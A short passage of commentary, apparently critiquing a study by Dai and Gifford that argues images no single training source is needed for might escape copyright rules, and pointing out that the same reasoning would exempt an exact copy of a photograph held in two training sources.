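An unattributable image still depends on the training data, since a model trained on nothing would produce only noise. But it doesn't depend on any one source while the others remain, and the study did not remove several sources at once. Dai and Gifford suggest that such images might escape copyright rules that depend on access to a particular work, because the model did not need any particular work to produce them. The same argument would exempt an exact copy of a photograph, as long as two separate training sources each contained the photograph.
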